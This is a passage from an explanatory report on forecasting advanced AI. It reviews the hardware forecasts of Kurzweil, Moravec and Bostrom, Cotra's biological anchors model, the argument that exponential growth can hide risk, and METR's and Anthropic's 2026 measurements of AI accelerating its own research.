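At the same level of spending, one year's new machines in the mid-2040s would do 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times as many as all human brains. Kurzweil chose that threshold himself, but with a threshold of a million times human capacity, the same growth would have given a date only a little over four years earlier.

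Published versions of his milestones also differ. Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, listed a $1,000 computer 1,000 times as powerful as a brain for 2030. In the reconstruction, a $1,000 computer is only ten times as powerful as a brain in the early 2030s.

### What if the software is missing?

McCarthy's view leads to the most obvious objection, that a fast computer without the right program has no intelligence. A date based on computing power is therefore at best the earliest date a thinking machine could appear.

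Bostrom's forecast tested this objection. In a 2005 postscript he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, well past Moravec's figure for the brain. The supercomputer speed record had doubled about every 12.6 months since 1997, close to the faster rate he had assumed. The hardware forecast was good, but Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence. In 2008 he explained that he had only outlined "the case for" superintelligence by 2033, and that he put its probability below 50%.

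Moravec replied that programs tend to improve when researchers get faster computers. A computer running a million instructions per second could follow a white line, one running ten million could track patches of gray in an image, and one running a hundred million could follow a road. Faster computers also let researchers have programs learn from examples, as the best text-reading software did by the 1990s, instead of writing every rule by hand. Moravec blamed much of AI's earlier lack of progress on slow computers.

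In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines running 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050. He expected home computers to have that power about twenty years earlier, which left time to develop the software. His evidence covers vision, text and speech, and falls far short of human-level reasoning.

Bostrom thought researchers could get the software by finding out how the brain learns. He cited an experiment in which scientists rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, and that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the cortex is this flexible, a few general learning rules might produce most of its abilities, and programmers would not have to copy millions of specialized circuits. He made "a wild guess" that scientists would know enough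 about how the brain learns by about 2012.

Moravec doubted backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial neural networks, because it worked poorly beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers now use it to train vastly larger networks. That partly supports him, since an existing method became far more useful on faster machines. It also shows how hard it was in 1998 to predict when the software would arrive.

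### From running a brain to training one

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) tried to include the search for software in the calculation. She did the work at Open Philanthropy but cautioned that the conclusions were not yet the institution's view. She wanted to know when a project could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

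In training, a program adjusts a network's internal numbers, called *parameters*, until the network does well on large amounts of data. Researchers measure the computation needed to run a system per second, but they measure the computation needed to train it as a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

A machine that ran at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second for 32 years, the time Cotra allowed for a person to mature, would do about 10²³ operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about the same number, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review of Cotra's forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten. GPT-3 was clearly less capable than an adult. Either the brain does more operations than Moravec thought or artificial networks learn much less efficiently than children, so the computation needed to run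 a brain-sized system cannot simply be used to estimate the computation needed to train one.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, explained Cotra's steps in a summary of her report, which runs to over 200 pages. Her main estimates multiply three quantities:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of training examples

A *subjective second* is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second, which is three or four words for a language model. The *horizon length* is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Reading one sentence may be enough if the task is to answer a true-or-false question about it, while the horizon could be six months for a business decision that takes that long to pay off. Larger models need more examples, and Cotra used the behavior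 of existing networks to estimate how many.

The horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty, so she used three ranges for it. She also used three other comparisons from biology, and gave each of these six *anchors* a weight.

| Anchor | What training a transformative model would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
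| Short horizon | A brain-like network that learns from tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-like running cost, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network that learns from tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network that learns from tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
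| Evolution | As much computing as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Much more than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The medians for the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. The lifetime figure includes a large upward adjustment, partly because engineers' first designs are usually less efficient than nature's.

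These figures are for the algorithms of 2020. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computing needed every two to three years, up to a limit, and the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years. She projected that spending on the largest training run would rise fast until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the biggest economy's output.

These assumptions gave about an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. The forecast assumed that regulation or other events would not halt research. She thought its probabilities were too high for very early dates, because unforeseen obstacles would come up, and too low for late ones, because researchers would find other routes in the meantime.

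In 2022 Cotra moved her personal median ten years earlier, to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She thought she had underestimated, by nearly a factor of ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. The most important reason was that she changed the event she was forecasting. She had been picturing a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since such systems would quickly help to build the rest. Part of the shift therefore comes from forecasting an easier milestone, much closer to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

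### What went wrong with biological anchors

Astral Codex Ten concluded in 2026 that Cotra's original date was about twenty years too late. No transformative model has arrived yet, so this conclusion is based on newer forecasts, which mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and her median could still be right. The growth rates she used are easier to judge because there are now several years of data.

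John Crox did much of this checking in 2025, using Epoch AI's figures. Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, so she more or less foresaw the boom in giant data centers. She had not accounted for companies training their models for longer. Her biggest mistake was about algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Their efficiency instead rose by about 200% a year, which means it tripled annually.

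*Effective computing* combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate gives a factor of about 600 and the second about 140,000. In a simplified version of her calculation, going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to the medium-horizon training requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP takes about 21 years at the slower rate, which gives a date of 2041, and 11 years at the faster rate, which gives 2031. Cotra's own date was later because she expected growth to slow after 2025. Raising the training requirement a thousandfold would add only about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one.

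Critics had mostly attacked the anchors, especially the one involving worms. Astral Codex Ten found that the anchors mattered surprisingly little, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out. A model that keeps only the most plausible anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date.

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach to include AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the newer data into Davidson's model, he got about 2030. The faster growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from his assumption that the systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he admitted was hard to support with evidence.

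Cotra had taken her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and found that the amount had halved about every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 68% a year, far below the 200% a year that followed. Cotra then assumed an even slower rate, because researchers could aim directly at a narrow image test but had no such test for a transformative model. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2020, and later research found that efficiency improves much more slowly on easy tasks, where people have already made the simple gains, than on the hardest ones.

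She had warned readers that, of the model's four main parts, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". The blogger nostalgebraist quoted that line in an early critique and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. His main objection was that the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. That assumption turned out to matter less than algorithmic progress, which he had mentioned only briefly.

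Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, distrusted the whole method because he expected AI to come from some new approach that no trend in computing could capture. So far, progress has come mostly from more computing and better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so the date should be earlier whichever methods succeeded. He seems to have been right that the date should be earlier, although existing methods improved faster than he had allowed for.

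Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, blamed this overconfidence partly on her use of single values for algorithmic progress and computing prices. A range for each would have given early dates more weight, and a formal test might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress.

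Besides the growth rates, Cotra's guess that the algorithms of 2020 were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain may also be weak. She based it partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* passed on a reader's
 objection. David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provide little evidence about the algorithms of 2020. If the guess was 300 times too high or too low, the date would move by about four and a half years at the growth rate Cotra expected, and by about two and a half at the actual rate.

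## Why can a fast-growing danger look negligible for years?

A quantity that doubles at a steady pace seems too small to matter for most of its growth. People who judge a danger by its present size will dismiss it for most of that time, and may have little time left when they change their minds. This argument from low baselines is a common reason for thinking that AI risk could be close even when current systems look harmless.

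The waiting time comes from the same calculation that Bostrom and Moravec used for hardware:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

The threshold is the level at which a quantity becomes dangerous. A quantity at 1% of the threshold has to grow 100-fold to reach it, which takes fewer than seven doublings (log₂ 100 is about 6.6).

| Doubling time | Wait from 10% of the threshold | Wait from 1% | Wait from 0.1% |
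|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| 18 months | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 70 years | 233 years | 465 years | 698 years |

As in the hardware forecasts, an error in the doubling time usually matters more than an error in the starting level. If someone estimates the starting level at 1% when it is really 0.1%, they are off by a factor of ten, but this adds only 3.3 doublings to the wait. If the doubling time is three times as long as they estimated, the whole wait is three times as long.

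The bottom row of the table is a savings account that pays 1% interest. The example comes from *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first of four posts that the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in January 2018 for the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The account grows exponentially, but too slowly to make its owner rich within a lifetime, so a low baseline is worrying only if the doubling time is short.

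### Bacteria, a lake and a virus

Toback's *The AI Bottle* applies to AI a story that the physicist Albert Bartlett used to explain exponential growth. Bacteria in a bottle double every minute and fill it at noon. The bottle is 97% empty at 11:55 and still half empty at 11:59. A bottle four times the size would be full only two minutes later, at 12:02.

Toback suggests that AI might be at 11:55. Readers of the story know when the bottle will be full, but nobody knows the equivalent time for AI. He also assumes that the computing used to train the largest models doubles every 3.4 months, a rate that OpenAI published in 2018. The blog essay *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* says only that computing grows more than threefold a year, so the doubling time could be as long as seven and a half months. At that rate the last five doublings would take about three years instead of 17 months.

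An old animation from Mother Jones showed Lake Michigan filling with water as computers approached the power of the human brain. Writing on LessWrong after 2025, Prashant Kotak noted that the lake should now be full. At his rate of one doubling every 18 months, it would have been 10% full in 2020 and only 0.1% full, or about three inches deep, in 2010. Kotak expects machine intelligence to exceed humanity's by a factor of ten within six years. The water represents only computing power, though, and Bostrom had already observed that the hardware had arrived without the software.

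Kurzweil tells a similar story about the Human Genome Project. Halfway through its planned fifteen years, he says, scientists had sequenced about 1% of the genome, and critics expected the rest to take centuries. He replied that 1% was only seven doublings from the end, and the scientists finished in 2003. In a passage that *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes, he says people make such mistakes because they "intuitively assume that the current rate of progress will continue".

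Moravec used a low baseline to explain why AI had seemed stuck for decades. In his 1998 article he argued that computers became much cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but that laboratories mostly bought more of them, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). That is a hundred-millionth of his estimate for the brain, or nearly 27 doublings short, so thirty years of poor results were weak evidence that machines could not think. His example also shows how the formula can mislead, because computing got cheaper throughout those years while the computing power that each AI program could use hardly grew.

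*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* repeats the philosopher William MacAskill's comparison of AI with the early days of Covid. When the virus had infected only about 300 people outside China, news reports cautioned that it was too soon for alarm, but people who looked at the growth rate expected it to spread worldwide. If cases double every week, 300 become a million in under twelve weeks.

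The essay concedes that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than it was for Covid. A virus spreads until too few people are left to catch it or people change their behavior, so epidemiologists know why cases multiply and roughly how long that can continue. AI progress depends on money, chips and new ideas, which are harder to predict. The genome and Covid are also good examples partly because people picked them after the growth had continued. The SARS outbreak of 2003 also spread fast at first, but health authorities contained it after about 8,000 known cases.

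To get a date for AI risk from the formula, a forecaster needs a quantity that tracks the danger, continued growth in that quantity, and some idea of what level is dangerous.

### Does the quantity track the danger?

Sequencing the whole genome was the goal itself, and every Covid case is a harm, but AI researchers mostly measure test scores and inputs such as computing power.

Felten argued in his second post on the Princeton CITP blog that exponential growth in inputs may produce much slower growth in results. Computing power had grown roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades, but each doubling helped only a little with tasks such as finding better drugs, so human health improved far more slowly. His evidence from AI was computer chess. From the 1980s to 2018, computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the usual measure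 of chess skill, rose in almost a straight line.

Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo is really exponential improvement, and they had a point. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten addresses the objection and explains that a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time. Those are odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every another 100 points multiplies them by 1.8. In Freedom to Tinker's *Singularity Skepticism 4* (2018), he concludes that measuring intelligence is too complicated to lend easy support to claims that it is growing exponentially. This is a serious problem for the low-baseline argument, because if the same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on another, a forecaster can get very different dates just by choosing the scale.

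Chess also shows that a machine can overtake people suddenly even if its rating doesn't grow exponentially. Under the Elo formula, a program rated 400 points below a grandmaster should score about 9% against him, and one rated 400 points above him about 91%. If the program's rating climbs steadily, the grandmaster gets years of easy wins, then a short period of close games, then almost nothing but losses. Chess programs improved along Felten's straight line and still passed the world champion in 1997.

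The danger also depends on how well people can keep AI under control. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly test scores, may not reveal how much of their AI research companies have automated. Such data also don't establish whether human oversight can keep pace. The danger may not grow at all if oversight improves as fast as capabilities do, but even modest growth in capabilities could be dangerous if oversight improves much more slowly.

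### Will the growth last?

Felten asked what would happen to Good's intelligence explosion if machine design had the same diminishing returns as chess. If a machine's rate of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, a machine with 1,000 units would improve only three times as fast as one with 10 units. Under exponential growth, it would improve 100 times as fast. Over a time T, intelligence would grow like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten found this pattern very plausible for machine design but accepted that nobody could know for sure.

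The doubling time could also shrink, which would make the formula's date too late. Felten had written that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano replied in a comment on the first post that the human population's growth rate rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and then 1%. He agreed that growth must eventually slow as resources run short, but thought it an open question whether technology had already reached that stage or the economy could first reach growth of 10% or even 100% a year.

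*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* casts more doubt on the idea that growth could become infinite at a definite date. That would require the time between AI generations to shrink rapidly toward zero. If the first generation took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years. If each generation must take at least a month, growth can't become infinite by a definite date, although it could still be faster than exponential.

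Growth that runs into a limit often follows a *logistic* curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off in an S-shape. Toback mentions two possible limits for AI, electricity and high-quality human text, which companies might use up between 2026 and 2032. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic considered whether its own trends would level off. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thought this unlikely because it could see no flattening so far. That is weak evidence, because the turning point of a logistic curve is almost impossible to predict until it is very near, as Kevin Kenny, another commenter on Felten's first post, pointed out.

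How much a limit affects risk depends on how it compares with the dangerous level. For example, a quantity might be at 1% of that level.

| Where growth levels off | Wait, in early doubling times |
|---|---|
| No limit | 6.6 |
| Ten times the dangerous level | 6.8 |
| Twice the dangerous level | 7.6 |
| 10% above the dangerous level | 10.1 |
| Below the dangerous level | Never gets there |

It is true that all exponential growth ends, but this is only reassuring if it ends near the dangerous level or below it.

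Even a partial slowdown can give people much more time to prepare. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* claims that progress would be explosive even if the trends slowed by a factor of five. According to the essay, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, going from 1% of a threshold to 100% takes just under four years. At a fifth of the rate, it takes more than nineteen. Growth might still be explosive by historical standards, but governments would have fifteen more years to prepare.

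### How high is the threshold?

As with the brain's computing power, a thousandfold range of possible thresholds makes the date uncertain by ten doublings, or almost six years at one doubling every seven months. Part of that range may lie below the present level, and if the actual threshold is there, the risk is already serious.

A threshold of 100% may be too high for the automation of AI research. In a review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) criticized the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

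*Amdahl's law* gives a rough idea of how this could happen. If AI does some share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (1 − share) times as fast. Automating 1% of the work makes almost no difference, while automating 26% makes the job 1.35 times as fast, 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Someone worried about a tenfold speedup would therefore watch for 90% automation. The work left to people can hold up everything else, and The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

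### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (people work without AI) to AL5 (AI works alone). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

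Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5. Even if all the work reached AL4, people would still supervise all of it.

Claude also did the rating. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, as relayed by Vlădescu (2026) in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante*, one Claude agent went through internal messages and documents and found about 15,000 research and development tasks. A second system investigated how people and AI had done each task, and a third scored it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

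Taking 1% as the February level, three simple curves fit the two figures equally well.

- **Exponential.** Going from 1% to 26% takes 4.7 doublings. Claude's share did this in six months, so it doubled about every 1.3 months. It needs another 1.9 doublings to reach 100%, which takes about 2.5 months.
- **Logistic.** This curve levels off at 100%, and what grows steadily is the ratio of work that Claude leads to work that it does not. This ratio rose from 1:99 to 26:74, or about 35-fold, in six months. To reach 95:5 it has to rise another 54-fold, which takes a little under seven months.
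- **Straight line.** Claude's share rose by 25 percentage points in six months. At that pace the remaining 74 points take about 18 months.

| Curve | Claude's share 2.5 months after the August figure | When Claude leads nearly all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100% | Early November 2026 (100%) |
| Logistic | 61% | March 2027 (95%) |
| Straight line | 36% | February 2028 (100%) |

The uncertain starting level matters much less than the choice of curve. If Claude led only 0.5% in February, the waits become 2, 5.6 and 17 months. Vlădescu dates the 1% level to March instead of February, which would shorten all three waits by a sixth.

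The exponential curve must eventually stop fitting, because a share cannot exceed 100%. A logistic curve makes more sense if tasks vary in difficulty, since Claude would take over a few easy ones first, then most of the rest, then the hardest. But the hardest tasks could take far longer than a logistic curve implies.

Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, but on October 31 the August figure was still the latest that Vlădescu reported. METR studied Anthropic's work between August 12 and October 29 and found, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, that the company's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. This finding counts against the exponential curve because it is hard to reconcile with Claude leading all the work by early November, but it does not help much in choosing between 61% and 36%.

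METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Claude's share of leading work had meanwhile grown at least 26-fold, so that share is a poor measure of how fast the models were improving.

Other measures at Anthropic grew at different rates. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that AI agents' working hours at the company overtook employees' hours in March 2026 and were about six times as high by August, which implies a doubling every two months. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the value of the company's internal Claude use, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September, a doubling every month.

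Neither quantity is capped at 100%, so a forecaster could extend both for years and get alarming numbers, but it isn't clear what level of either would be dangerous. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, similarly argues that eight times as much code from Anthropic does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job.

Fast growth is even harder to notice when data arrive late. Anthropic warned in the filing for its share offering that it might detect an acceleration only after it had happened, according to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). If Claude's share really doubled every 1.3 months, a figure three months old would be about five times too low. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect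 in advance or to rule out.

One way to choose between curves is to fit them to older data and check how well they predict later measurements. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for four other measures of AI progress. A single new figure for Anthropic's index would help a great deal, because by mid-December 2026 Claude's share would be about 79% on the logistic curve and about 43% on the straight line.

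## What do the measured trends show, and is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's time horizon has a much longer record than Anthropic's automation index. It covers models from 2019 onward, and forecasters often extrapolate from it.

### How METR builds a time horizon

Most AI tests are useful for only a few years because models soon get nearly everything right, and the harder tests that replace them use different scales. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR got around this by combining three sets of tasks on a single scale.

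1. METR collects tasks in software and AI research. The shortest take a programmer a few seconds, and the longer ones include research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.
2. Human experts do the tasks while METR times them. Where no expert has done a task, METR estimates the time.
3. An AI model attempts the tasks, and METR records which ones it completes.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, describes this as a separate logistic curve for each model.

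The curve has two adjustable numbers, *h* and *β*:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)

When the task length equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. On METR's older set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a β of about 0.58, a very gentle slope. On that curve, the model would complete about 39% of ten-hour tasks and about 90% of seven-minute tasks.

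How reliable an AI system must be to cause harm depends on the kind of harm. A criminal who can tell when a break-in has worked needs only one success, and if each attempt independently has a 50% chance, at least one of five will succeed 97% of the time. An AI system that had to get ten steps right in a row, with an 80% chance at each, would succeed only 11% of the time unless it could catch its own mistakes.

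### From three minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite, with 228 tasks instead of 170. METR re-tested 14 models, including most of those in the table below. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR's results page.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
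|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | – |
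| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | – |

The intervals widen because METR was running out of difficult tasks. As Lee explains, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, covers nearly four doublings. David Rein of METR warned on Twitter that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. METR called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and it regards any value above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

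Human completion times are also less well established for the long tasks. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. If those estimates were all twice the true times, the longest horizons would be overstated by about the same factor, which is only one doubling.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated results on November 20. METR used a suite that includes much longer tasks, which raised the limit on the task length it can measure. The value for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model that autumn, comes from this update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

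If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled 2.9 times between Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about once every 97 days. The two values come from different task suites, so this is only a rough check, but there is no sign that the trend slowed in 2026.

### When would AI manage a month of work?

METR's January update gave three doubling times, 89, 131 and 196 days. They differ because METR fitted them to models released since 2024, 2023 and 2019. Each gives a date by which the 50% horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. Starting from the 320 minutes of Opus 4.5 in November 2025,

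log₂(10,020 ÷ 320) ≈ 5 doublings.

| Doubling time | Models since | Growth in a year | Date for a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2024 | 17-fold | February 2027 |
| 131 days | 2023 | 7-fold | September 2027 |
| 196 days | 2019 | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |

Where a forecaster starts the trend line therefore changes the date by 17 months. The fastest rate fits recent models best, but it is based on only two years of data, and METR gave no margin of error for it. The slowest rate is based on the longest period, including years when companies built models quite differently.

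The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because it changed the tasks in its test suite. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. In March 2026, METR also found an error in its curve-fitting. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which would delay the dates in the table by one or two months at most.

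Starting later, from GPT-6 Astra at 40 hours in September 2026, narrows the range a good deal because that model is about two doublings from a working month. The three rates then give dates between March and October 2027.

All of these dates are for a model that fails half the time. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. If that horizon grows at the same three rates, it reaches a working month in summer 2027, early 2028 or early 2029.

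A model with a month-long horizon might still not be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success, whereas much of a researcher's job is deciding what to work on. The November suite includes some work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

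This weakness is less reassuring about hacking than about research, because a break-in has an obvious test of success and so resembles the tasks on which models are improving fastest. A time horizon does not measure whether a model would try to do harm, or whether its developer's safeguards would stop it.

### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed?

Recursive self-improvement should shorten the doubling time. METR looked for this during its eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its assessment on November 5, 2026.

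Anthropic invited METR in and gave it unusual access. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it had access to, which includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to models.

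The main public evidence uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale by estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. Naam reports that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. A company whose models gained 14 points a year would therefore double their horizon about every 4.3 months.

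Using this index, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9. After considering all the evidence it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the earlier period, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

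These figures are for well-specified tasks. They also depend on how the index is scaled, which is the problem Felten raised about chess ratings. If a point near the top of the index represents less real progress than a point lower down, steady improvement will look like acceleration.

Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz writes that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise continued as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest models.

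#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted so long.

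The guess implies a smaller effect from AI than the headline figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI's help would be about 1.18 times as fast as before. AI would then multiply the pace by about 1.6.

This difference matters for judging whether Anthropic has reached a threshold it set for itself. As Rodriguez describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and the company plans to have much stronger security and monitoring by then. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, read the company's policy and METR's report and thought it already had. If only AI's contribution counts, a factor of 1.6 falls short of 2, but the uncertainty is wide enough that either Anthropic or Cotra could be right.

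Anthropic employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, those with the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

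Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This only partly conflicts with METR's guess, because METR ruled out training computation specifically, and spending also buys staff and experiments. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and a company that starts behind can speed up even if the field's leaders do not. METR warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its later growth look faster by comparison.

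#### What Anthropic removed

The public can check little of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and state that they depended on the missing material. It acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgment more than is ideal, and that its staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

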